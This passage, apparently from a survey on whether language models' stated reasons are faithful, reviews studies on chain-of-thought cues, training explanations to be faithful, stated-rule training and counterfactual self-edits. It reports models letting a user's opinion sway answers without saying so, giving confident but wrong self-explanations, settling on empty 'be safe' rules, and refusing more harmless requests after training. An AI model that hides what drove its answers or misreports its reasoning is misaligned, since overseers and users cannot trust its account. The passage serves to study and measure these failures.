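Much of the advantage of a chain of thought comes from the information it contains about the passage. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the new question was when that office was founded. The observer could then predict that the model would give no answer. Such information also helped the observer predict other models' answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama's own answers, and 18.2 on average for the other two models.

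The earlier study by Hong and Roth found no such difference between the two kinds of reason, and neither did Chen and colleagues. Their new questions were variants of the original question or followed from the explanation, whereas here the second question could be about anything in the passage. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the changed inputs, that is, on the domain D.

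### Training models to give better reasons

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tries to improve the reasons directly. In the main setting, the researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and a model answers with its reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the cue mattered, until the second model predicts correctly. The researchers then train the first model toward reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that led to wrong ones.

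In one test question, the user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, answered "no". In its reasoning, it mentioned the user's opinion but did not state that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, it gave the same answer but wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

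After training, the second model detected 87% of cue-influenced answers on a data set of logic problems, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Hase and Potts report an overall improvement of 35 points for such cues. When they instead trained and tested on varied changes to the question, the improvement was only 2 points. On two of the four data sets in that setting, the gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict, not from better reasoning. For cues that argue against an answer, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%.

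The large improvement is for a narrow kind of claim, that the answer would change without the cue. Such a claim does not imply that the model gives that answer whenever P holds.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, which are more varied. In one test, a user asks for a moral verdict and gives their own opinion, and the model has to predict whether its verdict would change if the user had left that opinion out. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" every time. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and in 9% of those where it would not.

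Training the model to explain its verdicts in its own words worked less well. After this training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion mattered, but also in 82% of those where it did not. A model with 397 billion parameters distinguished the two kinds of case better, giving that explanation in 61% and 31% of them respectively.

The researchers also gave these explanations of unusual behaviour to five models and asked them to predict the effects of changes to the prompt. Explanations from the untrained models did not help. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest of the five but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, and the strongest models could already predict fairly well from the conversation alone.

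Developers can also train a model to follow the rules it states. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, along with training the model to state more accurate rules. Another model wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its stated rules, and at first Llama refused only 36% of them. Training it to state more accurate rules raised this share to 92%. Training it to follow its rules raised the share to 62% and cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

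Rewarding agreement between rules and behaviour can produce empty rules. In early attempts, models often ended up with the rule "be safe" for every situation. Under the model's own interpretation of "safe", nothing it does can break this rule, just as no input can refute "the classifier labels x a reptile" as a reason for the label "reptile". Pres and colleagues had to ask for specific conditions and add other rewards to prevent this. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviour that does not appear during training.

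### Asking for a change instead of a reason

A model can also explain its answer by editing the input until the answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to do this for film reviews and for pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other. Each model labelled a text, changed as little of it as possible to get a different label, and then labelled the edited version. An edit succeeded if the second label differed from the first.

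This test needs less judgement, because the edit is an exact text that anyone can run. The models ranged from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

Asking the models to identify the key evidence before editing made their edits smaller and closer to the words people had marked, but those edits changed the label less often. An explanation can therefore look better to a person while describing the model less accurately.

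Model size has a less consistent effect on reasons given in words. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain rose with size in the Qwen 3 family, but they saw no clear trend among the leading commercial models. Hase and Potts found that, before training, their largest model's reasoning was no more informative about cues than their smallest model's, though it improved more afterwards.

A successful edit, like a contrastive explanation, shows only that a particular change alters the label, not that other texts with the same words get the same label.

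### How far to rely on a stated reason

The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured show that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but the model may not need special knowledge of itself to provide that information. To test this, they replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains that were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger. But the replacements still achieved between 88% and 95% of the original gain, so another model could have supplied most of the information.

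In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of the two, and the other model learned to predict its behaviour just as well. The two studies used different tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may need more training data to appear. Either way, an explanation can help a loan officer even if another model could have written it.

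The stronger objection to relying on these reasons is that they fail without warning. About 8% of GPT-5.2's explanations misled all five observers. At that rate, a lender who used them to predict 1,000 similar decisions would be badly misled about 80 times, and might not be able to tell from the wording which times those were. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

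These findings are compatible, because a reason can improve predictions on average and still have many exceptions. It makes sense to treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. One of CHIVE's investigations cost about $1 to $2, which is cheap for a decision that matters, but it cannot prove that the reason always holds.

A lender who needs a rule without exceptions can build it into the system. The language model would only judge whether an applicant's income is unstable, and an ordinary program would reject every applicant whose income the model marks as unstable. As with a concept bottleneck network, the model can still be wrong about whose income is unstable.
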